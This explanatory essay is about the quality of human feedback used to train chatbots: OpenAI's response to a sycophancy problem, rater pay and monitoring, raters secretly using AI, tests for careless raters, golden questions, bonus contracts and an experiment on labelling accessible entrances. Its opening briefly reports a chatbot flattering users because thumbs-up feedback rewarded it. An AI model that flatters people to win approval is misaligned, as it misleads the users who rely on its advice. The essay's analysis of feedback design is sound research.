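In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, adjust its training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy, and let users choose between several default personalities. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up clicks. Of these changes, the weight on long-term satisfaction addresses hasty judgments most directly, because it gives people time to find out whether the advice worked, though it could still reward flattery that people enjoy for months.

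In the second account, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. These commitments make it harder for favourable clicks to outweigh other evidence.

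OpenAI also planned to let interested users try some models early and comment on them. These volunteers can describe problems that a button click can't convey, but they are also self-selected, and people who sign up to test a chatbot may be unusually fond of it. No promise in either account specifically addresses how users who click differ from users who don't.

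## Paying and testing raters for effort

ChatGPT's users decide for themselves whether to give feedback, but a developer can tell paid raters what to judge, set their pay and test their work. How much this helps depends on whether the raters could do better by trying harder.

### What raters earn and how employers check their work

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one of these jobs, based on leaked OpenAI documents. Contractors read a real ChatGPT conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. Writing the summary and critique makes it harder to click through without reading, but it also adds work.

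Pay for rating AI outputs varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for civil rights attorneys. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job advertisements, reports that in early December 2026 the median rate for US roles in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Ordinary data workers earn less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 data workers surveyed in the United States. People who answer a union's survey may be unhappier with their jobs than most.

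Many also lack training or time. In the whole sample, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. Among the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. In 2023, people who rated Google's chatbot Bard sometimes had as little as three minutes per task, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

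Some employers may watch raters closely. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints in four European countries against Scale AI, whose Outlier platform hires freelancers to produce training data. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes the allegation that up to 19 trackers record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says contributors agree to practices it discloses. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). Even tracking this detailed would show only that a rater was busy, not whether they had checked the answer.

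Raters can also save effort by having an AI do the work. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors on OpenAI projects say colleagues lose their jobs for this, and one admits doing it. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, says it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Under their instructions, they must not use AI detectors, which are unreliable, or explain their suspicions to the rater, who could then hide the signs.

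Most of these signs appear in written comments, so reviewers would struggle to catch a rater who writes their own comments but copies an AI's choice of answer. If many raters did this, the developer would pay for human judgment and get an AI judge's preferences, such as a liking for headings and bullet points.

### Effort the company can't see

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The company (the principal) wants accurate labels, but the rater (the agent) has to put in the effort to produce them. The company can't see that effort, so it can't pay for it directly.

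Suppose a company estimates that a comparison takes three minutes and pays $0.75 for each, or $15 an hour. A rater who spends six minutes checking both answers earns $7.50 an hour, while one who picks the more fluent answer after a minute earns $45. Hourly pay would remove this reward for rushing, but it wouldn't give raters a reason to check the answers. To do that, the company needs to tie pay to some evidence of effort.

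### Testing raters when there is no right answer

Mistakes are poor evidence of low effort if careful people can prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a simple model. A rater judges a share η of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest, and the company tries to estimate η.

It can have an expert judge some of the same items and count how often the two agree:

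P(rater and expert agree) = (1 + cη) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the rater and the expert favour the same answers when both are careful. If each would pick a particular answer 90% of the time, c is 0.64, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert on 82% of items, compared with 50% for a guesser. If each would pick it only 60% of the time, c is 0.04 and the careful rater agrees on just 52%, which is almost impossible to tell from guessing.

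Many real comparisons are this close. Liu and colleagues estimated preferences in four public datasets and calculated how many items an expert would have to inspect to identify a careless rater. For three of the datasets, the expert would need 100 to 500 items, even with an ideal test that used the true probability of each choice. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, the expert would have to redo a few hundred each week, and the company might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

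Liu and colleagues propose showing the rater some items twice instead:

P(rater gives the same answer twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

where δ measures how often a careful rater's second answer is effectively a fresh guess. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater repeats 99% of their choices and a guesser still repeats 50%. The company needs no expert, and a rater with unusual tastes can pass.

Real raters may be much less consistent than that. In the small study mentioned earlier, people who judged the same pairs three days apart favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If they were fully careful both times, δ would be 0.64. The paper's lower bound on the estimation error implies that the company would then need about seven times as many repeated items as with a δ of 0.02.

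A more serious problem is that raters can take shortcuts and still be perfectly consistent. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pick it again when the comparison is repeated and get a perfect score. The model doesn't account for this because its careless raters choose at random. Swapping the order of the two answers would expose a rater who always picks the first one, but not one who picks by length. Paying for consistency alone would encourage raters to choose a simple rule and stick to it.

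### A bonus or pay for each test item

Once the company has a test, it must decide how to tie pay to the result. Liu and colleagues compare a contract that pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes with one that pays in proportion to the score. They measure both against an ideal in which the company can see effort and pay for it directly.

Both contracts fall short of the ideal because test scores involve luck. Most people dislike uncertain wages, so the company has to pay them extra to accept the risk. As the number of test items, n, grows, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with the bonus and 1/n with proportional pay. No contract can make it shrink faster than 1/n. Going from 100 test items to 400 would cut the shortfall by about 56% with the bonus and 75% with proportional pay.

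The bonus does worse because raters adjust to it. Suppose the pass mark is 80 out of 100. A rater who is 90% accurate is almost certain to pass, but could relax to 85% and still pass 93% of the time. A longer test makes it safer to work only a little above the pass mark, so raters reduce their effort until they again run some risk of failing. Under proportional pay, every extra mistake on a test item lowers the rater's pay, whatever their score.

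These rates apply to large numbers of test items, so they don't show which contract is better with ten. The theory also assumes that raters know their odds and adjust their effort precisely. Liu and colleagues illustrate the contracts with calculations and don't test them on workers. The students who counted coloured balls responded much more weakly to pay than standard theory predicts.

### Hidden questions with known answers

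Companies can also mix in test items whose answers they already know, called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the result for bonuses to a wide class of tests. As the number of golden questions n grows, the uncertainty about who gets the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), because raters adjust their effort to the test. If their effort were fixed, the risk of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with n.

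The theory suggests that a golden question should have a clear answer, because a wrong answer to a close question may be an honest difference of opinion. It should also look like the other items, so that raters treat it the same way. A survey-style check such as "Please select the first option" has a clear answer, but raters who spot it can pass without working carefully on the rest.

Liu and colleagues find suitable questions by using a reward model to score every pair and selecting the pairs on which it is most certain. Human experts can then remove any that are unsuitable. On most of six public datasets, the reward model matched the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred questions, since raters can learn to recognise a small set.

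Researchers compared golden questions with survey-style checks on 90 online annotators. For each type, they compared accuracy on the remaining items between annotators who got every test item right and those who got at least one wrong. The difference was larger with golden questions. This shows that golden questions are better at identifying accurate annotators, but not that they make anyone work harder. Some annotators who failed may have tried but found the items difficult.

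The two requirements can conflict because the items with the clearest answers are often the easiest, and people tend to skimp on the hard ones. The crowdworkers who nearly always noticed when a response answered the wrong question, but often missed factual errors, would have passed a test made up of obvious mismatches.

If the reward model used to choose test questions favours long answers, the "right" answer will often be the longer one, and raters who judge by length will pass. Experts should include pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer. The test also can't catch a rater who copies an AI's choices, because the questions are ones an AI model can easily answer correctly.

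Golden questions do work well against sabotage. A contractor told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Someone who reliably picks the worse answer does more damage than a guesser but is easier to catch, because they get nearly every golden question wrong, while a guesser gets about half right.

### A bonus for eight out of ten

The difficulty of the test items affects the bonus. Suppose a company hides ten golden questions in a batch of comparisons and pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least eight right.

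| Rater | Accuracy on test items | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 5% |
| Works carefully on clear items | 90% | 93% |
| Works carefully on hard items | 65% | 26% |

Suppose that working carefully through the batch takes effort the rater values at $7. The bonus makes care worthwhile if

bonus × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing by guessing) > $7

On clear items, care raises the chance by about 87 percentage points, so a bonus of just over $8 is enough. On hard items, it raises the chance by only 21 points, so the bonus has to be about $34.

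The company's average payment to a careful rater rises much less, from about $7.40 to $8.90, because it pays the larger bonus less often. The rater bears the risk, since even a careful one misses the bonus about three times in four and may reasonably conclude that trying isn't worth it.

If the pass mark were lowered to six, careful raters would pass on hard items 75% of the time, and a bonus of about $19 would be enough. But guessers would then collect it 38% of the time, and the average payment to a careful rater would rise to about $14. A longer test works better. With 100 hard items and a pass mark of 58, a careful rater passes 94% of the time and a guesser 7%, so the bonus can go back to about $8. However, 100 hard items with known answers are difficult to find, because someone first has to check each one carefully.

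### When pay raises accuracy

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested a real bonus for eight out of ten. They asked 307 people to label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for someone in a wheelchair. Half the participants could earn an extra £3 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were right. The researchers also randomly assigned one of three sets of instructions:

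- A vague standard said only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help.
- Incomplete rules said that the entrance must have no steps, apart from a small doorstep if technically necessary, and that any ramp must be safe and easy to use.
- Full rules added a maximum doorstep height of 2 cm and required a handrail on every ramp.

Accuracy was 74.9% with the standard, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 85.6% with full rules. The bonus had a smaller effect, with 80.1% accuracy among those who could earn it and 78.2% among the rest. It slowed people down from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds per image, so they seem to have tried harder without becoming much more accurate. The bonus made a statistically significant difference to accuracy only among people with full rules, who reached 86.7% with it.

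A likely explanation is that extra care helps only people who know what to look for. Someone given the vague standard can study a ramp for a minute without learning that it needs a handrail. With the full rules, people who took longer were also more accurate, while the other groups gained little from extra time. But a significant effect in one group and not in the others doesn't prove that the bonus worked better in that group.

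Full rules did better partly because the researchers had used the same rules to decide the right answers. A person who thinks a gentle ramp without a handrail is accessible isn't necessarily careless. The result shows that clear rules make people apply the developer's definition, but the developer still has to choose a good one.

People also mistook inaccessible entrances for accessible ones more often than the reverse. Those with the vague standard recognised only 60% of the inaccessible entrances, compared with 76% for those with the full rules. Half the entrances were accessible, but the vague-standard group must have labelled about 65% of all entrances accessible to get these scores. The full rules reduced this share to about 60%, which was still too high. An AI system trained on such labels would tend to miss barriers.

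Experiments on pay differ partly because the bonuses do. The bonus that made no difference to people checking emissions figures was worth 4% of the fee to an average participant, while the £3 here was two-thirds of the base pay of £4.50. (The paper also describes the £4.50 as an hourly rate. The task took less than five minutes, so on that reading the bonus was more than eight times the base pay.)

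People also have to believe that effort will win them the bonus. In the emissions study, only the most accurate tenth could win, so a participant's chances depended on how well the other participants did. In the entrance study, the target was fixed, and someone with 75% accuracy had about a 53% chance of reaching it. Even so, raising accuracy from 78% to 80% would have increased the chance by only 6 percentage points, worth about 18 pence on average.

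Pay can raise effort but can't supply missing knowledge or time. A developer can find out what limits raters' accuracy by giving some of them a bonus, others better instructions and more time, and a third group both. If the bonus raises accuracy but the instructions and extra time don't, low effort was the main limit.

### More labels or more care

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick labels or fewer careful ones. Suppose a careful label is right 90% of the time and costs as much as nine quick labels. The table shows how often a majority of nine quick raters would be right if their errors were independent.

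| Accuracy of one quick label | Accuracy of a majority of nine |
|---|---|
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 98% |

If quick raters are right more than 70% of the time, buying the nine quick labels is better than buying one careful label. Between 50% and 70%, the quick labels still help, but one careful label is better because weak attention greatly increases the number of votes needed. Below 50%, adding more quick labels makes the result worse.

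Developers often collect one label on each of nine different pairs instead of nine labels on one pair. The choice is similar, except that using different pairs also trains the reward model on a wider range of answers.

In the entrance study, average accuracy overstates how much a majority vote would help. Three people with the vague standard would together spend 7.7 seconds on an image. If each were right 75% of the time on every image, their majority would be right 84% of the time. But people with that standard were right on only about 60% of inaccessible entrances and 90% of accessible ones, and at those rates the majority would be right about 81% of the time overall. One person with full rules took 2.95 seconds and was right 85.6% of the time. Writing the rules also takes time, but the developer does it only once, so for a large dataset, writing clear instructions is better than adding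 raters.

The same arithmetic applies to paying for expertise. A lawyer at $400 an hour costs about as much as 27 raters at $15. If each rater takes as long as the lawyer and is right 60% of the time on a legal question, a majority of the 27 is right about 86% of the time. The lawyer is worth the money when an outdated but plausible answer fools most of the raters. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 14% of the time.

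A developer can decide how to spend its rating budget by having careful people check a random sample of each kind of item. If the quick labels are mostly right and the mistakes don't favour one kind of answer, buying more of them is enough. If the mistakes favour long answers, confident answers or the AI's own suggestion, the money is better spent on time to check, clearer rules or raters who know the subject.
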